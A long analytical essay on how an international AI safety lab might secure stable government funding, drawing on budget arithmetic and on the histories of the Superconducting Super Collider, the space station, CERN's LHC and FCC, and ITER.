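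Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a severe recession during the period. If it happens, each member has a 60 percent chance of leaving. Otherwise, each has a 10 percent chance. The average is still 20 percent:

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2

The chance of failure rises from 16 percent to about 21 percent for the lab with eleven equal payers, and from 21 percent to 24 percent for the lab funded heavily by its host. Spreading the cost still lowers the risk, but by about 3 percentage points instead of 5.

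With a hundred equal members, the lab would have less than a 1 percent chance of failing if their decisions were independent. If they shared a risk of recession, the chance would be about 20 percent, because a recession would almost certainly drive out more than thirty of them. Recruiting more members from the same group of closely linked economies would do little to reduce this risk. Members whose economies rise and fall at different times would help more, as would money from outside government budgets.

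A 60 percent chance of leaving is far too high, judging by the historical data. Most members would probably stay but underpay. If every member stayed but paid only two thirds of its contribution, the lab's income would still fall below the 70 percent line.

### Budgets for several years, and reserves

If members agree on several years of funding at once, the lab risks losing its money less often. ESA's three-year pledges and five-year science budgets work this way, as did the three-year renewals of the Halden reactor project in Norway.

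Member states still vote on funding at home each year, even after making a multi-year pledge. ESA also adopts yearly budgets, which are the binding basis for collecting money from members. Governments may also attach conditions to their pledges. In November 2025, all of Norway's subscriptions were subject to confirmation by the end of the year, and parts of Belgium's by the end of January 2026.

Inflation can also shrink a lab's budget in real terms, even if every member pays what it promised. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, a budget fixed in cash loses about 14 percent of its purchasing power over five years. ESA's science programme avoids this because its increase comes on top of inflation. For an AI lab, the relevant inflation might be in researchers' pay, which can rise much faster than consumer prices when companies compete for the same people.

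A reserve gives the lab time to adjust. If the host in the example left a €200 million lab, income would fall to about €109 million, while the lab would need at least €140 million to keep working. Covering the gap for two years would take about €62 million. Saving 5 percent of the budget, or €10 million a year, would build that reserve in about six years, but the host might leave sooner. Founders could shorten the wait by asking for a larger payment in the first year.

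A finance ministry facing cuts may also argue that a lab with €60 million in reserve does not need this year's contribution. ESA credits the interest on its cash to its member states, a sign that some members prefer to leave little money with the agency. An AI lab's founding agreement should let the lab keep the interest on its reserve, cap the reserve's size, and require more than a simple majority to return any of the reserve to members.

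### Paying for computing

Computing is difficult to budget for because two things change at once: the price of a given amount and the amount the lab needs. Suppose the lab spends €60 million a year on it, the price falls by 30 percent a year, and the amount required doubles each year. The cost changes by

0.7 × 2 = 1.4

so it rises by 40 percent a year. In the second year it is €84 million, in the third about €118 million, and in the fourth about €165 million, which would leave only €35 million of the lab's €200 million for everything else. If the amount required grew by 40 percent a year instead of 100 percent, the cost would fall slightly, to about €56 million in the fourth year. Nobody writing a five-year budget could confidently say which of these was closer to the truth.

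ESA's rule on overruns would work badly for the lab. A three-year computing programme planned at a constant €60 million a year would have a budget of €180 million. If the lab's computing needs doubled each year while prices fell, the programme would cost about €262 million, 45 percent over budget, and every participant would be free to leave. ESA does let participants adjust a budget for price changes without giving them the right to leave, but this would not help because the overrun would come from the lab's growing needs.

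The lab could budget for computing separately from salaries and basic running costs. Members would guarantee salaries and running costs for five years, and set the computing budget every year or two within limits agreed in advance. The lab would rent most of its computing on short contracts, which cost more per hour but do not leave it paying for outdated chips. In a lean year, it could run fewer tests and keep the staff who design them.

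Members could also promise the lab a share of the computing they already own. If a government offered 5 percent of the time on its national AI supercomputers, the lab's capacity would grow whenever the government upgraded them, without a new negotiation. A recession would delay upgrades, but the existing machines would remain available. A hostile government could still cut off access suddenly, so the lab would need enough cash reserves to rent replacements while it looked for another supplier.

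## Why Congress ended the Super Collider and kept the space station

A good funding formula doesn't help if a legislature decides to stop paying altogether. On 23 and 24 June 1993, the US House of Representatives voted on whether to stop funding two enormous science projects: the space station, a laboratory that NASA planned to assemble in orbit, and the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas. The station survived by one vote. The collider lost by about two to one, and Congress ended it that October.

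The two projects allow an unusually close comparison because the same members of Congress voted on both, faced the same budget deficit and had a new president, Bill Clinton, who supported both. However, the United States was paying for most of each project, so neither was a joint laboratory of equal partners. The comparison is therefore most useful for judging how a host or dominant contributor might treat an AI lab.

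### The votes

The station vote was on a bill authorising $12.7 billion for the project over seven years. The Los Angeles Times' *Funding for Space Station* reports 215 votes to kill the station and 216 to keep it. Voteview's *103rd Congress > House > Vote 253* lists 211 to 216, probably because it omits delegates from Washington, D.C. and the territories, whom the House allowed to vote at that stage.

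*House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, gives the next day's vote against the collider as 280 to 150. The institute later gave the count as 280 to 141, which matches the official roll call.

The Senate voted on the Super Collider and the space station in September 1993, after both had faced similar votes in 1992. AIP's *Senate Roll Call Vote on Space Station Appropriations* (1993) and *Back from the Precipice* (1993) give the Senate results.

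| | Space station: end – keep | Super Collider: end – keep |
|---|---|---|
| House, 1992 | 181–237 (43% to end) | 232–181 (56% to end) |
| House, June 1993 | 215–216 (50% to end) | 280–141 (67% to end) |
| Senate, September 1993 | 40–59 (40% to end) | 42–57 (42% to end) |

Senators treated the collider and the space station almost alike. In 1992 they had saved the collider in negotiations to reconcile the House and Senate bills, and in October 1993 the negotiators tried to save it again, but the House refused. A senior Republican who supported the collider tried to prevent a direct vote and lost by 159 to 264. The House then voted 282 to 143 to instruct its negotiators to end the project, and the Senate gave way.

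Ending the collider saved nothing in the first year, because the final law set aside $640 million to shut it down, the same amount Clinton had requested to build it that year.

### How the collider's price doubled

The collider would have sent two beams of protons around a 54-mile underground ring and smashed them together at nearly three times the energy planned for the later collider at CERN. In 1987 the Department of Energy told Congress that the project would cost $5.3 billion and be ready in 1996. By January 1991 the estimate had risen to $8.25 billion, with completion in 1999.

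Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) thought even that was too low. Rezendes (1993), in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, told a House subcommittee that the department had left out $1.2 billion, including part of the cost of the detectors that would record the collisions. Clinton's budget also proposed spending less each year and finishing three years later. This would add at least $1.6 billion, because the project would pay its overheads for longer and inflation would raise the price of later work:

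$8.25 billion + $1.2 billion + $1.6 billion ≈ $11 billion

More than half of the cost increase since 1991 came from an attempt to ease the pressure on yearly budgets. The collider's managers calculated that they could never finish it if federal funding stayed at $550 million a year, because overheads and inflation would consume most of the money after 2000. Clinton's plan provided only slightly more than that for 1995 to 1997 and relied on a large increase in 1998, after the next presidential election. An AI lab with high fixed costs could face the same problem if its members kept paying, but more slowly.

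Bad management added to the cost. GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) found that the main construction contractor was 51 percent over budget and 19 percent behind schedule. A non-profit association of 79 universities managed the project and had given low priority to the accounting system for tracking costs. The system produced its first monthly report in December 1992, and the reports were still inaccurate in June 1993.

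Poor accounting also made small expenses politically dangerous. On the day of the station vote, a congressman told the House that the collider's contractor had billed taxpayers $18,403 for coffee and $21,369 for office plants, according to the Congressional Record (1993). These sums were trivial in an $11 billion project, but they were easier to understand than the collider's technology.

The Super Collider had cost about $2 billion when Congress ended it. The Harvard Crimson's *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives* cites Congressional Quarterly's figures of 14.7 miles of tunnel and more than 7,000 jobs, while the Los Angeles Times reported 11 miles. By either count, workers had dug less than a third of the ring.

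### Looking for partners too late

According to Physics Today, the United States originally planned to design, build and pay for the collider alone. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb write in their history *Tunnel Visions* (2015) that fear of losing the lead to Europe pushed American physicists towards a national machine and away from the world laboratory that some of them wanted. Members of Congress began demanding foreign money as the cost estimates rose.

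The department set its goal of raising $1.7 billion abroad in January 1991, when there was little left for partners to decide. The collision energy had been part of the plan since the mid-1980s, and the department had chosen the Texas site in 1988. Other countries also had doubts about a project that the Reagan administration had promoted as a way to restore American leadership, according to an American Physical Society (APS) report on a later discussion among historians and physicists.

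GAO's *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) reports that by September 1992 the Department of Energy had agreements worth about $15 million, less than 1 percent of its goal for foreign contributions. None of this was cash, and the foreign laboratories had completed only $3.6 million of the work. India had pledged $50 million in equipment but had signed an agreement for $1 million.

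Even the $15 million depended on generous accounting. The department agreed to pay Russian institutes $5.6 million for parts that it valued at $14.8 million, based on American prices, and recorded the difference as a Russian contribution. The saving was real if the American estimate was right, but the department was mostly buying parts at a low price.

South Korea offered the work of scientists and engineers, which the Department of Energy valued at $30 million. American officials wanted magnets instead. Korean companies were willing to donate a prototype magnet if they could sell the project the remaining magnets, or at least bid for the contract, but the department would promise neither. Under ESA's geographical return rule, the Korean request would have been normal.

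Most of the foreign money, more than $1 billion, had to come from Japan because Western European countries had committed their physics budgets to CERN. Japanese officials told the auditors that Japan would contribute only if both the administration and Congress strongly supported the collider. But Congress was waiting for foreign money as a sign that the collider deserved its support. The 1992 House vote must have made the Japanese more cautious, and their caution gave the collider's opponents another argument.

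In January 1993 the department admitted that it could count on only $400 million from abroad by 1999. That left a $1.3 billion gap for American taxpayers to fill.

Founders of an AI lab could avoid this problem by signing up the main contributors before choosing a site or fixing the research programme. They could also make the first pledges conditional, with each government agreeing to pay once others had committed, say, 70 percent of the budget, so that none had to go first. This would slow the start, but a host that goes ahead alone may end up with a national laboratory that other governments see no reason to fund.

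### What the station had that the collider lacked

The United States had signed an agreement on the space station with Canada, Japan and nine European countries in 1988, five years before the House vote. Europe and Japan were to supply laboratories, and Canada was to build a robotic system to help assemble and maintain the station. If Congress had ended the project, these governments would have been left with expensive equipment designed for a station that didn't exist.

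Because payments depended on available funds, the agreement protected the station more through diplomacy than through law. Canceling the station would have angered close allies, while canceling the collider mainly disappointed governments that had not yet paid for anything.

Work on the station was also spread more widely. NASA had divided it among centres in Texas, Alabama, Maryland and Ohio, whose contractors hired suppliers elsewhere. The collider had suppliers outside Texas too, but its tunnel and laboratory were in one county south of Dallas.

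Contracts did not persuade every member of Congress to support the station. One opponent from New York noted that it brought the state $19.38 million and 153 jobs, which is $126,666 per job. According to AIP, the member said that "if what we are looking for is a jobs program", that was a reason to vote against the station. Spreading contracts thinly can give many members a reason to support a project, but only a weak reason for most of them.

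By the time of the vote, Clinton had chosen a smaller, cheaper design for the station, so members could vote for it and tell constituents that they had also cut its cost. Slowing the collider's construction, by contrast, reduced yearly spending but increased the total cost.

The space station, a project begun during the Cold War, gained a new purpose in September 1993, when the American and Russian governments agreed to work towards a joint station. The Clinton administration hoped this would keep Russian engineers in peaceful work after the collapse of the Soviet Union and discourage the sale of missile technology.

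In June 1993 the station survived in the House by one vote, and five days later the House approved its funding by 24 votes. In June 1994 the House voted 278 to 155 against another attempt to end it. AIP (1994) credits the larger majority to the redesign, the lower cost, the agreement with Russia, and intensive lobbying by NASA and the White House. The Russian agreement may have made the station much safer from cancellation, but it came too late to explain why the station survived in June 1993.

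Keeping the station took money from other NASA programmes. Dick Zimmer, who co-sponsored the amendment to end it, told the House that a subcommittee had just cut $165 million from the space shuttle to help pay for the station. He also blamed the station for delays to environmental satellites and for the switching off of a working probe at Venus. As an opponent, Zimmer had every reason to blame the station, but an AI lab faces a real danger of losing money in the same way. A research ministry that has to protect a larger project could easily cut a €30 million contribution to the lab.

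### Which explanations fit the votes

The deficit put both projects in danger. Jim Slattery, who wrote the amendment to end the collider, told the House that without a $300 billion deficit, members would not have to worry so much about such projects. The Los Angeles Times article *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993) attributes the station's narrow margin to the budget-cutting mood and the arrival of 114 new members.

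But the deficit does not explain why the House chose to end the collider rather than the station. The station bill authorised an average of about $1.8 billion a year, nearly three times what Clinton wanted for the collider in 1994. Members who cared only about saving money had more reason to end the station.

The 1992 votes help separate the general mood from each project's own problems. From 1992 to 1993, the share of voting House members who voted to end the station rose by about 7 percentage points, and the share who voted to end the collider rose by about 10. The deficit and the new members may explain most of the rise common to both projects, while the bad audits of early 1993 may have added a few points to the vote against the collider. This is a rough estimate, because the new members may not have viewed both projects the same way.

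A gap of 13 points already existed in 1992, before Clinton's redesign, the Russian agreement and the audits of 1993, so those events can't have caused it. The remaining possible explanations include the station's foreign agreements, its wider spread of contracts, its larger past spending and the public appeal of astronauts.

The end of the Cold War affected both projects, but probably hurt the collider more. Kevles, in *Good-bye to the SSC*, argues that American physicists owed much of their political power since 1945 to their association with national security. Riordan (2000), in *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider*, also emphasizes the end of the Cold War, which changed priorities for science and increased the pressure to cut deficits. In June 1989, a few months before the Berlin Wall fell, the House voted 330 to 93 against cutting the collider's funds, according to Voteview's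 *101st Congress > House > Vote 108*. Three years later a majority wanted to end the project. But the cost estimate had also risen by billions of dollars by then, so the change in votes doesn't measure how much the Cold War mattered.

Poor management better explains why the collider's position worsened than why it started at a disadvantage. Riordan and colleagues describe repeated clashes between physicists and engineers from the defence industry. In *A Bridge Too Far* (Physics Today, 2016), Riordan concludes that the project was beyond the physicists' capacity to manage. But the station also had rising costs and redesigns, and the House kept it, so mismanagement alone does not seem to have been enough to end a project.

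The lack of foreign money probably did matter in the House, which passed a bill in 1990 setting conditions for the collider. According to a later research summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, House members had expected at least $1 billion from abroad, and the failure to get it contributed substantially to their opposition. AIP reports that critics repeatedly raised the issue but that senators cared much less about it, which fits the Senate's nearly identical votes on the two projects.

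The effect of jobs is harder to judge. A study could test it fairly directly by comparing members' votes with each project's spending in their districts. That method could not measure the effect of the foreign agreements, because those were the same for every member. With only two projects, there is no reliable way to tell whether the allies or the contracts did more to save the station.

The one-vote margin is also a reason for caution. If one member had changed sides, the station would have lost the June vote, although the Senate could still have rescued it. Luck also contributed to the station's larger majority five days later. NASA's administrator had spent eight hours telephoning members, but AIP notes that many were absent because the House was voting on a Monday.

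The collider's supporters argued that Congress should keep its commitments. George Brown, who chaired the House science committee, said that young scientists were trying to make rational decisions about their careers, so Congress should make up its mind and "stick with it". His argument is close to Kydland and Prescott's about promises, but it persuaded too few members. Some scientists welcomed the cancellation. AIP's *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993) includes a complaint that federal agencies were rejecting more than two thirds of grant applications while the collider consumed $11 billion. An AI lab that took money from existing safety grants could make enemies of the people best placed to defend it.

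### Does money already spent protect a project?

People often assume that governments will not abandon a project after spending heavily on it. Such sunk costs shouldn't affect a decision about what to do next, but politicians may dislike admitting that they wasted money. A nearly finished project may also be worth finishing because the remaining cost is small compared with the benefit.

GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) predicted that the collider's funding would become more secure as construction advanced, even if costs rose and other countries did not help. The House voted to end the project two months later, and Congress ended it sixteen months after that.

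One problem was that the cost of finishing the collider had risen even as the government spent money on it. In 1987 the government expected to finish it for $5.3 billion. By the autumn of 1993 it had spent about $2 billion and still needed roughly $9 billion more, or close to $8 billion without the $1.2 billion that the department had left out of its estimate. Members who looked only at future costs therefore had more reason to cancel the collider than they would have had at the start.

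The station's survival is weak evidence that sunk costs protect a project. The station had received about $9 billion by June 1993, but it differed from the collider in many other ways, and NASA had spent part of that money on designs it no longer planned to build.

The Department of Energy estimated in March 1994 that closing the collider would cost $568 million, and Texas asked for $539 million back (GAO, *Superconducting Super Collider*, 1994). If Texas had received all of it, the total would have been about $1.1 billion. This is the cost of leaving, E, in the condition for membership described earlier. It was small compared with the $9 billion needed to finish the collider, so it offered the project little protection.

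The Mirror Fusion Test Facility is a clearer test because it had no construction left to pay for. The US government spent $372 million on this experimental fusion machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Workers finished it in February 1986, and the laboratory mothballed it the next day because budget cuts under President Reagan had removed the money to operate it, but not the money to build it. The machine sat unused for a year while other researchers took parts from it, and the government formally cancelled it in 1987.

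There were also scientific reasons to abandon the machine. A smaller experiment had shown serious problems with the design by the early 1980s, and a rival type of fusion machine was performing better. These results made further spending harder to justify, but they were also a reason to stop construction earlier. Instead, the government kept paying to complete a machine that it did not intend to use.

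An AI lab could be in a similar position if members bought its computers with a large opening grant but left funding for salaries and electricity to yearly votes. This is another reason for founders to secure funding for running costs before making a large first purchase.

Riordan and colleagues think a collider with half the energy, or a billion-dollar extension of the Fermilab laboratory near Chicago, would probably have survived the budget cuts. Smaller projects are easier to manage, and an established laboratory already has buildings and experienced staff. A safety lab costing €200 million a year might likewise benefit from starting inside an existing institute.

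But smaller projects can lose their funding too. The Mirror Fusion Test Facility did, even though it cost far less than the collider and belonged to an established laboratory. So did SuperB, a particle collider that Italy planned to build near Rome. To keep costs down, its designers shortened the ring from about 2.2 kilometres to 1.25 and planned to reuse parts of an American accelerator and its detector. The estimated cost still reached about €1 billion, and the Italian government cancelled the project in November 2012, during the eurozone debt crisis, more than a decade after planning began. Most of the work until then had gone into design, so SuperB is a poor test of whether sunk costs protect a project. It was vulnerable because it relied on one government to host it and provide most of the money, and that government was under severe pressure to cut spending.

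## How CERN and ITER came through budget crises

SuperB depended on one government, whereas treaties bind several governments to pay for CERN and ITER. CERN has run accelerators since the 1950s. ITER began as a joint design project in 1988, and its reactor is under construction at Cadarache in southern France. Both have had partners leave or threaten to, and both still existed in late 2026. They survived by accepting lower budgets, simpler designs or later deadlines.

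### Britain considers leaving CERN

In March 1984 the British government set up an inquiry under John Kendrew, a Nobel-winning biochemist, into whether Britain should leave CERN. Its scientific adviser, the physicist Christopher Llewellyn Smith, later ran CERN and recalled the episode in *Christopher Llewellyn Smith*, an interview by Riordan (2010). The government was cutting the budget of the research council that funded most British science outside medicine. The cost of CERN stayed the same, so the cuts fell on other fields, and scientists in those fields had little sympathy for CERN.

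Some American scientists later had the same complaint about the Super Collider, and an AI lab could provoke it too. Suppose a ministry has €100 million a year for AI safety and owes €30 million of it to the lab. If the finance ministry cuts that budget by 20 percent, the lab still gets its €30 million, but the money for universities falls 29 percent, from €70 million to €50 million. Stronger treaty protection for the lab therefore means deeper cuts for other researchers in a bad year. Paying the contribution from a separate budget line, perhaps the foreign ministry's, would avoid this.

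Kendrew's inquiry concluded that Britain should stay but that CERN should cost less. According to Llewellyn Smith, ministers on a cabinet committee then called CERN a waste of money because they thought Margaret Thatcher wanted to hear it, and Thatcher overruled them. He told this story some 25 years later and doesn't say he was present. If his account is accurate, Britain's membership depended on one person's opinion.

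Britain made its continued membership conditional on an outside review of CERN's management. The physicist Anatole Abragam led the review panel, which included senior industrialists and the head of a bank. This was a fairly constructive use of a threat to leave, since better management would benefit every member state, while a discount for Britain would have shifted its costs to the others.

### The hosts pay extra for the Large Hadron Collider

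CERN's next big project was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would smash protons together in the laboratory's existing 27-kilometre tunnel. In spring 1994 CERN put the cost at 2,660 million Swiss francs. To finish by 2002, it needed 500 million francs more than it expected to receive. It hoped that non-member countries would cover most of the gap because their scientists would use the machine, but those countries were unlikely to commit before CERN's members had approved it. Japan and the US Congress had similarly waited for each other to commit to the Super Collider.

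The price was also suspiciously low. Llewellyn Smith recalls that his predecessor, Carlo Rubbia, had told the members to expect about 1.9 billion francs, but the engineers then estimated 2.8 billion. Llewellyn Smith's team cut a couple of hundred million from the design and found arguments for presenting the remaining cost as close to the old figure. It also underestimated the cost of the underground halls for the experiments. CERN's managers, like the Super Collider's, thought they might lose the project if they gave an honest price.

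In June 1994 Germany and Britain withheld their approval until France and Switzerland, CERN's two host states, agreed to make a special contribution (Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, 1994). That November a minister told MPs that a host normally pays an extra 10 percent of the cost of such a facility. Britain and Germany wanted 290 million francs towards a cost of 2.9 billion (Hansard, 1994). The minister gave no examples of this norm, and Britain had an interest in a high figure.

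Foà, who was CERN's research director, wrote in *Meeting an Unprecedented Challenge* (1995) that the hosts eventually promised about 200 million francs. This was about 7 percent of the minister's figure for the construction cost. CERN's Council, where the member states decide on programmes and money, approved the collider on 16 December 1994.

Neither side had a very strong bargaining position. The tunnel was already under French and Swiss soil, so Germany and Britain couldn't threaten to build the collider somewhere else. They could refuse to build it at all, but that would have hurt their own physicists too. The host countries had more to lose, because without a new collider the laboratory would gradually have shrunk, along with the local spending it brought.

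The Council avoided depending on foreign money by approving a collider that members could afford alone. Under the plan described in CERN (1994), the collider would start in 2004 with some of its magnets missing and reach full energy in 2008. If non-members promised enough money by 1997, CERN would instead build the whole machine in one stage. Non-members could therefore see that the project would go ahead without them, and that their money would improve it and speed it up.

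CERN obtained contributions to the Large Hadron Collider from Japan, India, Russia and Canada, and the United States planned to contribute $530 million (CERN, 1996). American physicists needed a new machine after Congress cancelled the Super Collider, so CERN thought it fair to ask the US government to help pay for the one it was planning. In December 1996 the CERN Council decided to build the full collider by 2005.

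An AI lab could begin the same way, with a programme its first members can pay for and a published list of what it would add if others joined, so its founders would not have to wait for the United States or China.

The members charged CERN a price for their approval. They froze their contributions in cash for three years and planned to raise them by only 1 percent a year after that, while assuming inflation of 2 percent. By 2004 the contributions would have lost about 12 percent of their purchasing power:

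1.01⁷ ÷ 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 0.88

### Germany asks for a discount

In August 1996, twenty months after the approval, Germany announced that it had to reduce its contribution. *Collider slides off course* (Times Higher Education, 1996) reported that Germany was demanding a cut of 8.5 percent, and that any resulting delay could endanger American funding. Germany cited the cost of reunification. Other members replied that it already had a discount for this, and many delegates suspected that it really wanted to cut public spending in time for the single European currency, according to the article.

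No change of government was involved. Helmut Kohl was chancellor when Germany approved the collider and when it asked for the cut.

Germany threatened to leave CERN and rejoin on different terms. A German official told Physics Today that his country had never wanted to leave and only wanted to change its status (*CERN Council Decides to Build LHC Now—and Pay for It Later*, 1997). A member can use an exit clause in this way to renegotiate what it pays. The founders of an AI lab could weaken the threat by stating in advance that a returning member must pay at least its old share for, say, ten years.

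The other members refused to give Germany a special deal, and the Council agreed to cut everyone's contributions instead. Measured against the levels members had planned in 1994, the cuts were 7.5 percent in 1997, 8.5 percent from 1998 to 2000 and 9.3 percent from 2001.

This was fair to the members but expensive for CERN. Its annual budget was 938 million francs, and Germany paid 22.5 percent of it. On those figures, the first year's cut saved Germany about 16 million francs and cost CERN about 70 million. A discount for Germany alone would have cost CERN less than a quarter as much, but it would have encouraged the next government in difficulty to ask for one too.

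A general cut also gives other finance ministries a reason to support it. Britain and a few others joined Germany in calling for steep reductions. A 1994 voting rule required budget recommendations to have the support of members that together paid 70 percent of the budget. Germany and Britain paid more than a third, so together they could block any budget. Llewellyn Smith, by then CERN's director-general, told Physics Today that outvoting them would not have produced a stable solution anyway.

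For an AI lab, a loan might work better than either kind of discount. A member in a genuine crisis could defer part of its contribution for two or three years and repay it later with interest. The lab would need reserves or credit to cover the gap, but other members would not save money by asking for the same arrangement.

### How CERN absorbed the cut

CERN protected the collider and cut spending almost everywhere else. The Council allowed it to spread payments for the machine until 2008, three years after the planned completion, and to borrow from banks in the meantime. In 2002 CERN borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank. Borrowing made sense because the members had promised not to let their contributions fall further before 2008, so CERN had a fairly predictable income to repay its debts.

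Personnel costs made up about half of CERN's budget. In 1997 CERN cut take-home pay by 2.5 percent and gave staff five and a half extra days of leave in return. Even before the German demand, it had expected to shrink from 3,000 staff to 2,300 within ten years. It also closed the Omega spectrometer, which had served 50 experiments over 25 years, and a ring for slow antiprotons that had produced the first atoms of antihydrogen.

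A Dutch delegate warned in Physics Today that CERN's plan worked on paper but had no contingency for unexpected costs. By 2001 the LHC's costs had risen sharply. In Physics Today's *CERN grapples with LHC cost hike*, Roger Cashmore, a research director at CERN, blamed the missing contingency and the 1996 cut, which he put at 900 million francs. The vice president of the Council, a German official, said that managers had not taken the tight budget seriously and had even started new programmes, and both explanations could be right.

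The collider first ran in September 2008, broke down after nine days, and restarted in November 2009. In 2012 physicists used it to find the Higgs boson, a particle they had sought for decades. By then the members had cut CERN's income again. After the financial crisis they reduced their contributions by 135 million francs over five years, and CERN again protected the collider by slowing other work, as *CERN Approves Revised Plan* (2010) reports.

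Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, argues that the difference between the LHC and the Super Collider was the willingness to see the project through. Canelli, who represents Swiss science on CERN's Council, notes that the laboratory reduced its permanent staff by about 800 to pay for the LHC. Willingness mattered, but the LHC was also much easier to complete. CERN already had a tunnel, working accelerators to feed the new one, and thousands of employees. The LHC's price was about $1.9 billion, compared with $11 billion for the Super Collider, although CERN's figure left out most of its staff costs.

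*How much is too much?*, an analysis of collider costs as a share of national income, credits the LHC's success to cost sharing among European countries. Sharing kept each country's bill small, but it also meant that CERN had to satisfy nineteen finance ministries. In 1996, one ministry alone brought about a cut in all the other countries' payments.

### Austria stays and Russia goes

Austria announced on 7 May 2009 that it would leave CERN after fifty years of membership. Its science minister, Johannes Hahn, wanted to spend the money on other research. Austria contributed about €20 million a year, which was 2 percent of CERN's budget but around 70 percent of Austria's spending on memberships in international research organisations. Physicists protested, and tens of thousands of people signed a petition. On 18 May Chancellor Werner Faymann overruled Hahn, and Austria stayed.

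Austria's departure would barely have harmed CERN financially, but the episode shows how a small member sees a large subscription. Hahn's complaint resembles the one British scientists had in 1984, and Faymann, like Thatcher, settled the matter as head of government. Under the treaty, Austria could not have left before the end of 2010, which gave the protesters time. Supporters of an AI lab might find it harder to raise a petition in its first years, before many researchers in each country had worked there.

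Russia's case was different because it was never a member, only an observer with a cooperation agreement that came up for renewal every five years. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Council suspended Russia's observer status and let the agreement lapse on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost access to CERN. CERN also had to find about 40 million francs to replace parts Russia had promised for a collider upgrade. It kept a separate agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow, despite objections from Ukrainian scientists and others.

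ITER kept working with Russia, which is a full member and makes parts that the reactor needs. A huge Russian magnet left St Petersburg by ship in late 2022, eight months into the war. To remove Russia, ITER's partners would have had to break a treaty and replace the missing parts, whereas CERN's members only had to let an agreement expire. An AI lab that wanted China to take part without full membership could use a renewable agreement, which would be easier to sign than a membership treaty but also much easier to end.

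### The next collider

CERN expects to run the LHC until 2041 and wants to follow it with the Future Circular Collider (FCC), in a new 91-kilometre tunnel. The first machine in the tunnel would collide electrons with positrons and cost 15.3 billion Swiss francs (about $19 billion). That is eleven times CERN's annual budget of roughly 1.4 billion francs.

Germany, which pays 21 percent of that budget, objected early. At a Council meeting in February 2024, its research ministry called the financing plan "extremely vague" and said that the FCC "has to be considered as not affordable". *Current view to FC @ CERN* (Lilienthal, 2024), a set of slides from the ministry, repeats the statement and puts the German share at €4–5 billion. Since 21 percent of the 15 billion francs in the same slides would be about 3.2 billion francs, the ministry had apparently added a large allowance for overruns.

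The slides give three reasons why Germany had little room to pay: a constitutional limit on borrowing, a court ruling that obliged it to fund climate policy, and its promise to NATO to spend 2 percent of national income on defence. These would bind a government of any party. The ministry still called CERN's future its highest priority and expected to keep Germany's annual contribution, then €267 million, constant "at best". It treated the existing laboratory separately from the new machine, and Germany's treaty obligations covered only the laboratory.

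Three other members said they were undecided, as Research Professional News reported in *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe’s nuclear research organisation*. Germany's particle physicists disagreed with their ministry and, in a statement for CERN's strategy review, made the FCC their highest priority for the next machine.

On 22 May 2026 the Council unanimously adopted a strategy that names the FCC as the preferred next project, a vote that required no payment from Germany. The Council asked managers to develop a "financially feasible funding plan" and aims to decide in 2028 whether to build the FCC, according to CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026). In October 2026 CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, was still trying to persuade European governments that they could afford it, and Germany remained reserved, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC*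 (2026).

In 2025, a fund set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, the Breakthrough Prize Foundation and other donors pledged a combined $1 billion, the first private gifts to a major CERN project. CERN's own charitable foundation had raised just over 17 million francs since 2014. The pledges still cover only about 5 percent of the project's cost.

The two-stage approach of 1994 will be hard to repeat. Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) describes a reduced version of the FCC that would save about 15 percent but still cost some 13 billion francs. More than a third of the full cost is for digging the tunnel, and a smaller machine would need nearly all of that digging. CERN therefore has to find several billion francs from outside its budget before it can start. China might help, since its physicists want to join the FCC after their government left their own proposed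 collider out of its plan for 2026 to 2030. But they say they will propose their collider again if CERN has not approved the FCC by 2029.

CERN's present work is also vulnerable because some of its funding falls outside the treaty. Members' contributions pay for the laboratory and its accelerators, but national agencies pay separately for much of the detectors. *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI’s Cern funding withdrawal* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates joined an open letter in November 2026 against a decision by UK Research and Innovation, the main British funder, to withdraw money for an upgrade of one of the LHC's four large detectors. Britain could cut this money and remain a member in good standing. If an AI lab left its members to fund visiting researchers or computing through national grants, those grants would be the easiest for them to cut.

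### ITER becomes smaller and gets the Americans back

ITER grew out of a summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and Euratom then designed a reactor together. By 1998 they had a design that would produce 1,500 megawatts of fusion power, but it would cost more than any of them wanted to pay.

Congress cut the American fusion budget by about a third in 1996 and ended funding for ITER in 1998. The United States left the project when the design agreement expired. It broke no promise by leaving, because no country had yet agreed to build the reactor.

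Europe, Japan and Russia carried on and asked their engineers for a reactor at half the price. The new design, finished in 2001, was meant to produce 500 megawatts, ten times the power used to heat the reaction. The partners gave up the original goal of a reaction that could keep itself going without outside heating. The American departure was only one reason for the change. Japan also had budget problems, and none of the remaining partners was eager to pay for the original design. Still, losing a major partner before construction gave the others a chance to choose a reactor they could afford.

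President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 that the United States would return to ITER. By then the project was cheaper and had a finished design, and several countries were competing to host it. China and South Korea joined the same year, and India followed in December 2005.

The United States was absent for about four years. A partner that left an AI lab for that long would return to different models and probably different researchers. Even so, the American case is a reason to let a country that leaves rejoin, and to show it that the work has continued.

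### The contest for the site

Europe wanted to build ITER at Cadarache, and Japan wanted it at Rokkasho. In December 2003 the six partners split evenly, with China and Russia supporting the European site and the United States and South Korea supporting the Japanese one. The argument lasted another eighteen months.

Both sides improved their bids. France doubled its own offer to about €900 million, and the European Union threatened to go ahead without Japan. They settled in Moscow on 28 June 2005. ITER went to France, and Japan received a long list of compensation:

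- European-funded contracts, which raised its companies' share of the work to about 20 percent although Japan was paying about 10 percent of the cost;
- a fifth of the staff positions;
- European support for a Japanese director-general;
- a set of related fusion projects, mostly in Japan, towards which Europe would pay about €340 million, half of the cost.

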